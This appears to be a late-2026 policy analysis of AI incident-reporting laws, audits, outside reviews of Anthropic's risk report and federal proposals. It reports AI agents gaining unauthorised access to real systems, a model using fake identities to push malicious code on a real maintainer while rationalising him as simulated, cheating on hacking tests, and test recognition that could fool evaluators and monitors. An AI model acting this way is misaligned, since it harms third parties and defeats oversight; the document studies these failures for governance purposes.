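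New York could narrow its gap without a new law. The RAISE Act lets its office write rules and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could ask developers to report whenever a model gains unauthorised access to someone else's systems. A developer might object in court that the legislature had already decided which incidents count, but the office would have a decent argument based on the Act's wording. Spangler reports that Hochul has suggested the state could also require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", so the state seems willing to go beyond reporting requirements.

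### Overlapping laws and their cost

Londono (2026), in the Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and that a federal law should replace the states' laws. The number of laws is growing. The GW Regulatory Studies Center counts nearly 1,200 AI bills introduced in the states and 150 enacted, though most do not concern frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists further bills on frontier models in Michigan and Massachusetts.

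For frontier developers, the objection is weaker than it sounds. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. OpenAI has endorsed the three laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". An incident that met every definition would require reports to five bodies: two in Illinois and one each in California, New York and the EU. That would be a nuisance, but the states require almost the same few facts, so a developer could write one short report and send it to all of them within 72 hours. The EU report would take more work, mostly on the root cause, which the company ought to be investigating anyway.

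Because New York and Illinois copied California's definition, a company that owes no report to one state will usually owe none to the others. Different definitions would make compliance harder, but an incident that one law missed would be more likely to fall under another. If New York's office widened its reporting rule, the laws would be slightly less uniform, but the public would be better off.

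*As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the startup advocacy group Engine, warns that a template designed around the largest developers still affects the startups that build on their models. Those developers could raise prices or delay releases. But the audits, registration fees and fines for missing reports apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and an annual audit should cost little compared with what those companies spend on training, so the indirect effect on startups is probably slight.

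The computing thresholds are harder to defend. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. The states' threshold already looks too high, since Anthropic told California's legislators that one of the models in its recent incidents was not a frontier model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would cover more such models, along with some that pose little danger. The AI Office's power to grant waivers is a sensible remedy for that, and the states have no similar power.

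*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason to keep specific tests out of statutes, but a weak reason to avoid audits if auditors can change their methods as the models change.

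### Auditors without a rulebook

Illinois requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but the standards for auditing company accounts don't cover how to judge whether a developer can contain its agents. Ninia Linero of TechNet, a technology industry group, told legislators in May that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Representative Didech, who sponsored the bill, replied that small specialist firms and the big international accounting firms could do the work.

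Both have a point. The firms exist, but their competence is largely untested, and Linero's objection applies even to good firms, because two of them could reach opposite conclusions about the same company. Ziosi and co-authors, who support SB 53's approach, also think California needs a stronger evaluation ecosystem. The delay until 2028 gives auditors about 18 months after the law's signing to prepare. Brundage and colleagues would use such time to set up an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards that could strike off firms for poor work. Waiting for perfect standards would be a mistake, because auditors will learn what the standards should say mostly by doing audits.

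The more serious danger is box-ticking, which Brundage and colleagues also fear. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. The audit partly achieves this, and it supplies the systematic check that ARI found missing from SB 53. But the auditor largely applies a standard that the developer wrote. A promise to monitor every agent with access to the company's network is far more useful than a promise to "monitor internal models as appropriate", but it is also much easier to break, so the audit gives a cautious lawyer another reason to prefer the vague wording.

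The requirement to assess internal controls should help, because an auditor can criticise weak controls even if the developer's framework didn't commit it to anything better. It would also help if a state official were willing to object to vague frameworks before the audit starts. But the maximum fine for a first missed audit is $1 million, and a thorough audit of a company with thousands of staff might well cost more. A large developer that cared only about money could sensibly pay the fine once. It would then face a fine of up to $3 million for a repeat, as well as bad publicity, which would probably worry it more than the fine.

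An annual audit also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI's agents went from their first note on an internal server to the attack on Hugging Face in about two months, and an auditor who had left in April would have seen none of it. Brundage and colleagues want a new review after a major release or a serious incident, with automatic monitoring in between. Illinois requires neither, but its auditors could recommend both in their first reports.

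## Outside checks on Anthropic's claims about its own models

Illinois's required audits will not begin until 2028. Until then, outside review of an American developer's safety claims is mostly voluntary. Anthropic underwent several such reviews in 2026. METR checked some of the company's arguments that its models posed little danger, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had an accident with one of those models.

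### Anthropic's case for a low risk

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on the models it had by 15 July, including Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model it does not plan to release. It rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. SB 53 requires Anthropic to publish a safety framework, but it does not require anyone outside the company to check the argument for a rating like this.

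The argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims, and most of them support one of three propositions:

- The models lack the ability. Anthropic thinks they are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the skill to do serious harm without anyone noticing.
- The models lack the inclination. Anthropic expects little harm from the misbehaviour it already knows about, and thinks it very unlikely that a model has severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has found. It also expects little harm from misalignment that appears only in particular situations or that somebody built in on purpose.
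- Safeguards would stop them. Anthropic thinks its monitoring and controls would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of these cases, but rates this only "somewhat likely" if a model has pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about.

The remaining claim is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.

Anthropic offers four kinds of evidence against hidden, pervasive misalignment in its models: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad models, its training of the current models, and its tests of their behaviour. It thinks two of these make such misalignment "unlikely" and the other two only "somewhat unlikely", yet it concludes from all four that the danger is "very unlikely". That conclusion can be valid only if the four kinds of evidence would not all mislead in the same way. A model that recognises tests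 could undermine at least two of them, the behavioural tests and the experience with earlier models, which also came partly from testing. Anthropic lists test recognition among the report's limitations, along with the chance that abilities will change suddenly as models grow.

Anthropic published some bad news about itself. The Next Web found an admission that filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months of conversations with contractors. The headings in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* mention agents that had run unmonitored and unrestricted with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment, which is harmless as long as no one treats it as an outside review.

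### What METR made of it

On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

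They had read an internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Someone with only the public version would also have concluded that the risk was low, but they would have been wrong about why, or at least much too confident. If the risk is low because of good monitoring, it may stay low when the next model arrives, but if it is low because the models aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, a more capable model could end that protection within months. A board deciding how much freedom to give the next model would want to know which explanation it was relying on.

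The doubt about Anthropic's methods matters at least as much. If those methods would have produced a rating of "low" even when the true risk was moderate, readers can learn very little from the rating.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report, so their agreement is not a second, independent measurement of the risk. If Anthropic had failed to notice a problem, METR would have had almost no way to find it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but cut nothing. METR made small changes after the company commented, but kept its conclusions.

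An earlier review ended similarly. In February Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its Opus 4.6 model automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in May, but said it would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence to rely on. Much of that evidence came from a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response, which would be a modest benefit of outside review.

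### More access, more redactions

The terms later improved. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that on 15 October Anthropic announced near-employee access for six METR staff. They received company hardware, workspace and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and the company gave up any veto over publication of their risk analysis. Jurkovic and colleagues had started work earlier and did not benefit from these terms.

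METR published the first results on 5 November. They concerned automated research, where the fear is that AI systems will speed up AI development beyond what people can oversee. METR had access to extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is an awkward finding for the company.

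The public could see little of that data because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In November METR saw far more than the one document it had seen in October, but it could no longer publish everything it wrote and had to ask readers to trust it.

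Anthropic explained that it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This is a better reason than most, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would increase the risk that METR was assessing. But removing the information leaves the public unable to check the point on which METR and Anthropic disagree. A government office that could read the full version in confidence would solve most of this problem. Illinois will not have such an office, because its law entitles officials only to redacted audit reports.

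### Counting incidents

METR had previously examined Anthropic's internal models for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which covered such models at four companies between 16 February and 16 March. METR stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

METR's catalogue of 44 incidents cannot be used to calculate an incident rate, because nobody knows how many runs the incidents came from. It also cannot be used to rank companies, because a company that reported nothing would look best. Anthropic's documents supplied 21 of the incidents, which may mean that its models misbehave more, that it looks harder, or only that it publishes more. METR's *Progress Report* plots incidents by deceptiveness and by "overreach", meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended. This is more useful than the total,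 because one determined break-in matters more than a hundred trivial shortcuts.

Anthropic's own search for incidents shows how easily such counts can miss some. On 30 July the company disclosed that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts had found three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff noticed the omission in August while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

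Preparing the evidence for METR led Anthropic to notice the gap, a benefit that would not appear in a list of METR's findings. The larger search shares a weakness with METR's work at OpenAI, because Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first filter had flagged. Reassuringly, the search found the four known incidents again.

Anthropic's early interpretation of these incidents was also too charitable. Nathan Calvin of Encode complains that the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later retreated from this claim (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the letter better.

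### A test that caused an incident

AISI's accident happened in the last week of July. Its staff were using 122 runs to test how well seven models could break into simulated networks. They had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which was common in such tests.

Between 25 and 28 July, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to the code of a real open-source project unrelated to the test, and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code examined it safely. UK AISI's *Incident Report* found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because people were alert.

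| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

These figures have the denominator that METR's catalogue lacks, though they describe one unusual set-up and say little about ordinary use.

Some of the blame belongs to AISI. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. The test also had no real-time monitoring. Some task instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended solution, and in seven of ten such runs Mythos 5 tried it anyway, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But the faulty instructions do not explain all of the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed.

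On 21 July, four days before the trouble started, UK AISI published a post reporting cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. Like OpenAI, it knew that models broke the rules of such tests but underestimated how far they would go.

AISI reacted faster than OpenAI. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour, and AISI told the public a week later. California's SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois place the duty to report on developers, so they would not have required an outside evaluator to report any of this.

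The accident complicates the case for giving evaluators more access. AISI's models were much like the unfiltered versions that the EU's code of practice suggests giving to evaluators. Anthropic's four incidents also happened in tests that an outside partner had built. Each extra organisation with an unfiltered model is one more place where containment can fail. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access and is adding live monitoring. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) accepts that a test environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves. Evaluators should have to meet that standard before they get an unfiltered model.

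### Two accounts of one attack

Anthropic's first response focused on the test. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes its view that the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation" about how to evaluate capable agents safely. By October the company was much more critical of its model, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

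AISI published its own analysis on the same day, 23 October. The two accounts are not fully independent, because the organisations had discussed their findings and a few researchers at each could read the unredacted transcripts. But AISI had run the test and held the records, so the developer needed evidence from the evaluator, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement.

| | AISI | Anthropic |
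|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Replays of the worst run with altered information, and 100 simulated scenarios for eight models | The transcript of the worst run, records of the other eight runs with unsanctioned actions, and its own comparison of models |
| Mythos 5 against other models | The most aggressive | The most aggressive |
| Newer Anthropic models | Far fewer attacks | Far fewer attacks |
| Why they did better | Better alignment or better recognition of tests; AISI cannot tell which | Better alignment training may have contributed |

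Agents on long tasks regularly summarise their work so far and continue from the summary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI took such a summary from just before the attack, added facts showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the model continue in a simulation. With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When AISI also added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

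A model's answer to a question about right and wrong can be a poor guide to what it will do during a hard task. Five of the other six models in this experiment showed a similar gap between their answers and their conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning" by Mythos 5, which kept finding bad reasons to believe that its victim was part of the simulation. For example, it often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI too because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favoured the conclusion that the victim was simulated, which let the model carry on.

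Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's own finding that its offline monitor would probably not have flagged an earlier attack by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning made the attack look justified. METR had based its low opinion of the monitoring on different evidence, the withheld examples, so the two findings support each other fairly well.

AISI thinks the cause may be training that rewards finishing the task, but it lacks the information about Anthropic's training needed to find out. Anthropic has that information, but it also has an interest in concluding that its newer training works. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for further review, which should help establish the facts of the incident but will not settle whether training was the cause unless Anthropic also opens its training records.

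### When a model recognises the test

In AISI's 100 simulated scenarios, researchers gave each model a hacking challenge and measured how often it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
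| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros in the table mean different things. GPT-5.5 held back mostly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might score much worse. METR has a broader version of this worry about Anthropic's risk report.

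The newer Anthropic models look excellent, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, then:

measured rate = rate when it does not recognise the test × share of tests it does not recognise

Test recognition alone could explain the fall in attack rate from 60 per cent for Mythos 5 to 0.3 per cent for Mythos 5.1 only if the newer model recognised 99.5 per cent of the tests (60 × 0.005 = 0.3). That is unlikely, so Anthropic is probably right that better training explains part of the improvement. But if Mythos 5.1 recognised 95 per cent of the tests and never attacked in those, its attack rate in the rest would be 6 per cent (0.3 ÷ 0.05), twenty times the measured figure. Counting the runs in which a model mentions a test does not settle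 how much recognition contributed, because a model might recognise a test without writing so.

Suspicion can also distort results in the other direction, because a model that thinks nothing is real may attack more freely than it would if it believed the situation was real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated. AISI advises against discounting Astra's 32 per cent for that reason, since Mythos 5 attacked a real person in July while insisting that he was simulated. A model can do just as much damage when it wrongly believes it is in a simulation.

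The live results partly support the simulations. In July's live test, the share of runs with misbehavior was about seven times as high for Mythos 5 as for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulation, Mythos 5 attempted delivery almost nine times as often as Sol. Mythos 5 did worse in both tests, although they counted different things and Sol's live figure comes from a single run.

When models can recognise tests, evidence from real work becomes more valuable, because a model has less reason to suspect that it is being tested. This evidence can still be affected, since some models claim to be in a simulation even when they are doing real tasks. Staff who use a model every day see it in situations that nobody designed, and may notice when it behaves differently than it did in tests. In the earlier invented example, where evaluators catch 40 per cent of problems and employees catch 30 per cent, the employees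 add 18 problems in 100 that the evaluators missed. If test recognition cuts the evaluators' rate to 20 per cent, the employees add 24, but the two checks together catch only 44 problems instead of 58.

That extra value depends on staff being free to talk. In September Anthropic announced an agreement for METR to investigate its four incidents. The agreement permits employees to share confidential information, so they will have written permission for the kind of conversations that Korbak believes he lost his job over. It also gives METR transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents. The investigation will run for eight weeks at first, compared with METR's six days at OpenAI. Both sides must agree to any extension, so Anthropic could still let the investigation end before METR has finished asking questions.

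## Voluntary commitments and federal proposals in the United States

METR got good access to Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it, but another developer could refuse. A federal law could require every frontier developer to admit evaluators, publish the evaluators' findings and let staff speak to them. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a law. The main federal measure was a two-page accord that six companies had signed voluntarily.

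### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to adopt it on the same day. The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies should set up:

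- Internal controls monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep models from hacking or accessing technical systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

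These layers address OpenAI's failures in July quite well. A team whose job was to check the monitoring might have noticed how little of it covered research tests. The promise to prevent unintended hacking applies no matter how little damage the hacking does, so it covers the attack on Hugging Face, which California decided was too small to report under SB 53.

People outside the company get much less from the accord. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish the findings or send them to a government. Each company can pick and pay its own auditor, and faces no penalty for ignoring a bad finding or never hiring an auditor. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced an enforcement mechanism. The phrase "morally binding" in the title is Trump's.

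The accord resembles the financial controls at companies listed on American stock exchanges, but leaves out two useful parts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying the outside auditor, so that managers do not choose who inspects them. The same committee must run a confidential channel for employees' complaints about accounting. The AI companies could adopt both rules without waiting for Congress. Even then, the directors' independence would be hard to guarantee at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes and can replace them.

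The omission of employees looked worse by the end of the day, after the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had disregarded safety warnings from staff months before the company's agents first broke into other organisations' systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Two days after the signing, it was reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. Under the accord, the board committee would hear from auditors and control teams, but an engineer whose warning an executive had dismissed would have no promised route to it. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring an anonymous channel whose reports reach directors. CSIS found whistleblower protection in most of the frameworks it compared, but not in the earlier voluntary commitments that companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

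### The defenders' case

The accord's main advantage is speed, since six companies agreed to it while Congress was deadlocked. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier House task force's ideas for legislation, and called consensus "elusive". Even Amodei, who wants a law, complains about the pace of politics, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions to Treebeard, a tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

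A voluntary accord is also flexible, since companies can change their controls whenever their models change. Nor does it depend on an international agreement. A treaty to control advanced AI would need China's consent and some way to verify compliance, while an American company can hire an auditor within a week. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions open. ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) found investors and founders delighted with the hands-off approach.

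David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, thinks companies have a basic duty to make their products safe and should not need the government to tell them to slow down. After the signing, he said the companies were "accepting responsibility". In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he also suggested that fears of AI were "becoming a panic". He has a point about duty, because the developer has the logs, the staff and the power to stop a test, but OpenAI already had that duty in June, when its staff let the test continue.

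Trump expects the companies to watch their rivals as well as themselves, and predicted that they will be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a motive to expose one another, but they cannot read one another's logs. Trump also said it was very hard for an outsider to "get into these models" because they are so complex. But METR's researchers learned a good deal about OpenAI's agents in six days, so the complexity seems a better reason to hire experts than to do without them.

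### Ways to enforce a promise

Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that voluntary rules need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Both criticisms are right about the accord on its own, but other laws could give it some force.

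California's SB 53 is the most promising law for enforcing the accord, because it makes large developers' published safety frameworks binding. If OpenAI or Google added the accord's four layers to its framework and then failed to hire an outside auditor, the attorney general could sue. The accord does not require companies to add these layers to their frameworks, and a cautious lawyer would advise against it. Still, a journalist or senator could easily ask whether the signatories have put their promises into their frameworks.

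Lawsuits could also discipline AI companies. Sacks prefers product liability to government approval of models, according to Constantin (2026) in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. Two organisations have already brought a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball, they accuse the company of breaking California's computer fraud law and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

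Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, and a court can order the company to hand over evidence. However, victims can sue only if they know who harmed them. The moderator of the German wiki, for example, spent the summer deleting pages without knowing whose agents were making them. Liability therefore works better alongside a disclosure rule. It is poorly suited to catastrophes, because the damage could exceed what the company can pay.

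### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

In June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation, which its *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises. The framework would require developers to test their models and publish a summary of the results and a safety framework, much as California does. Developers would also have to publish regular risk reports and engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. Anthropic has since drafted a bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, developers would report imminent risks within 72 hours, and the government would have to meet a high threshold before it could block a model.

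The developer would still hire the evaluator, which raises the usual concern about inspectors paid by those they inspect. Registration would help if the department used it to check evaluators' competence and could deregister those who did poor work. Because the threshold for a government order is high, many bad findings would not lead to one. Publication would therefore matter a good deal, since customers, investors and legislators could respond to findings below the threshold.

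Anthropic wants federal law to override state law only within the specific safety functions that the federal law covers. States could still regulate matters such as child safety and consumer protection. But SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois regulate the safety of frontier models, so they are the state laws most likely to be overridden. That would be a bad exchange if Congress replaced Illinois's annual audit with something weaker. As safeguards, Anthropic's framework would let states keep their full authority if there were no strong federal law, and complying with the federal rules would not protect a company from claims under state law.

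In July, three senators, the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had been close to proposing a similar bill in the Senate when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to...*, relaying the news site Punchbowl, reports that the company wanted compulsory public disclosure of the risks from AI systems and objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions. Compulsory disclosure would have helped outsiders, but dropping the injunction power would have removed a way to act on what they learned. It is a little worrying that one company's objections could hold up a bill meant to regulate it.

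### Amodei's November plan

Amodei went further in his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

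A power over training would cover a stage that release rules miss. A power to block releases would not have affected the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. The three-month wait would also give evaluators some time. About three months passed between METR's arrival at OpenAI in July and its October report on the company's monitoring, whereas it had only six days to examine the attack.

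Embedded evaluation is weakest when the evaluator needs to report a problem. Even with near-employee access at Anthropic, METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. An evaluator who can alert a regulator in confidence would be far more useful than one who can only publish what the company allows. If the company also chose the evaluator and could end the arrangement, the evaluator would have the same reason to be tactful that METR's researchers admitted having at OpenAI.

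### Reports and audits in the House bills

The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, puts more emphasis on reporting. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares it with the Great American AI Act, the broader draft that came before it. The earlier draft gave developers 15 days to report an incident, while the FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would also create the first federal register of large frontier developers, which would be public, and require companies to disclose who ultimately owns them.

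Three of the bill's four kinds of critical safety incident do not require harm. This is a clear improvement on California's definition, in which only the provision on deception applies without harm. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would be much more likely to qualify under the bill.

The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether the audit industry remains independent of the developers it audits. This could expose a problem that no single audit would show, such as three firms earning most of their income from two developers. But the office could only report a conflict of interest, and someone else would have to end it. The post describes the government's position under the bill as "We can see a lot, but still only act on large events".

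Representative Nathaniel Moran has drafted a narrower bill. According to Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*, developers would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents. The department would then have 48 hours to alert Congress to the most serious cases. The draft includes no penalties, which is a serious gap because a company could choose not to report without being punished.

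The Medicare breach gives a rough idea of how useful the deadlines would be, assuming that it qualified under each bill and that the deadlines ran from 12 August. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by that date and emailed the Australian agency on 10 September.

| Bill | Report due | Days before OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (72 hours) | 15 August | 26 |
| Moran's draft (7 days) | 19 August | 22 |
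| Great American AI Act (15 days) | 27 August | 14 |

The deadlines in the fastest and slowest bills differ by only 12 days, while OpenAI took 55 days to notice the breach.

### Resident examiners

Another proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would put resident examiners inside frontier developers, on the model of banking and nuclear oversight. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating U.S. nuclear power plant, and federal bank regulators keep teams at the largest banks. In both industries, the government picks the inspectors and the companies largely pay for them through fees. None of the voluntary reviews of 2026 had the company pay for reviewers it did not choose.

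A resident examiner at OpenAI could have seen the agents' notes in May, the network scan in June and the resumption of tests in July without waiting for a report. Of the federal proposals, resident examiners best address incidents that a developer overlooks or misunderstands. They could also learn how staff behave when no inspection is under way.

The nuclear regulator publishes most of its inspection reports, while bank examinations are confidential, partly because bad news can cause a run on a bank. AI would probably need a mixture, in which the fact that a developer has a serious fault would be published quickly, but details that would help an attacker or a rival would stay confidential. Nuclear and bank regulators can both order a company to change or stop what it is doing. Without an agency that had the same power, an AI examiner could do little more than report what they found.

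Examiners can also see a problem and fail to get it fixed. The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, found that the bank had left 31 supervisory warnings unresolved. Putting examiners on site at AI companies would improve detection, but further steps would still be needed to stop the problems they noticed.

Staff could probably speak more freely to a government examiner than to a private evaluator. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would probably protect an engineer who told a federal examiner about a serious danger, but not one who told an auditor hired by the company, as auditors are under the White House accord. A law that relies on private evaluators should therefore also protect disclosures made to them. It could also copy the term in Anthropic's latest agreement with METR that permits employees to share confidential information.

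### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*, meaning that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, for instance by enforcing rules that keep out their smaller rivals. He had made much of this case in a Bloomberg interview in September. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview, relays his complaint that OpenAI and Anthropic form a duopoly and should attend to their products instead of the rules that govern them. Amodei had asked for an antitrust exemption so that developers could discuss slowing down together. Sacks saw this as bargaining over a duty the companies already had.

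The antitrust concern is reasonable, because antitrust law exists to prevent agreements like one between competitors to develop products more slowly. Such an agreement could hurt customers even if the motive was safety. Any exemption should be narrow, and a government official should attend the talks.

The charge is less convincing against the rest of the plan. A waiting period before using a much stronger model would bind whichever company had one, so it should not increase the leader's advantage. Musk and Altman, who compete with Anthropic, supported Amodei's September call for a slower pace, but this is only modest evidence against capture because large companies can share an interest in keeping out smaller ones. A high revenue threshold, such as the $500 million that the states use, would protect start-ups better than any assurance from their rivals. Anthropic's June framework also rejects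 legal immunity for companies that comply, and a company trying to capture its regulator would surely want that immunity.

In the same interview, however, Sacks called transparency and audit standards a good idea if the auditors were truly independent and had no cosy relationship with any AI company. That condition is hard to meet. METR, for example, accepted free use of OpenAI's models and relies on developers' goodwill for access. Government examiners would depend less on goodwill, but they could still grow close to the people they work beside or hope to work for the company later. Rotating examiners between companies and making them wait before joining one would reduce both risks.

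### The bills after the midterm elections

Trump can still veto bills after the midterm elections on 3 November, and he remains president until January 2029. He still opposed federal legislation on AI safety when he signed the accord. Unless he changes his mind, supporters will need two thirds of both chambers to override a veto. The accord gives him some room to change his mind, because it includes a clause stating that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into laws or regulations. Its signatories could use that clause to ask for legislation.

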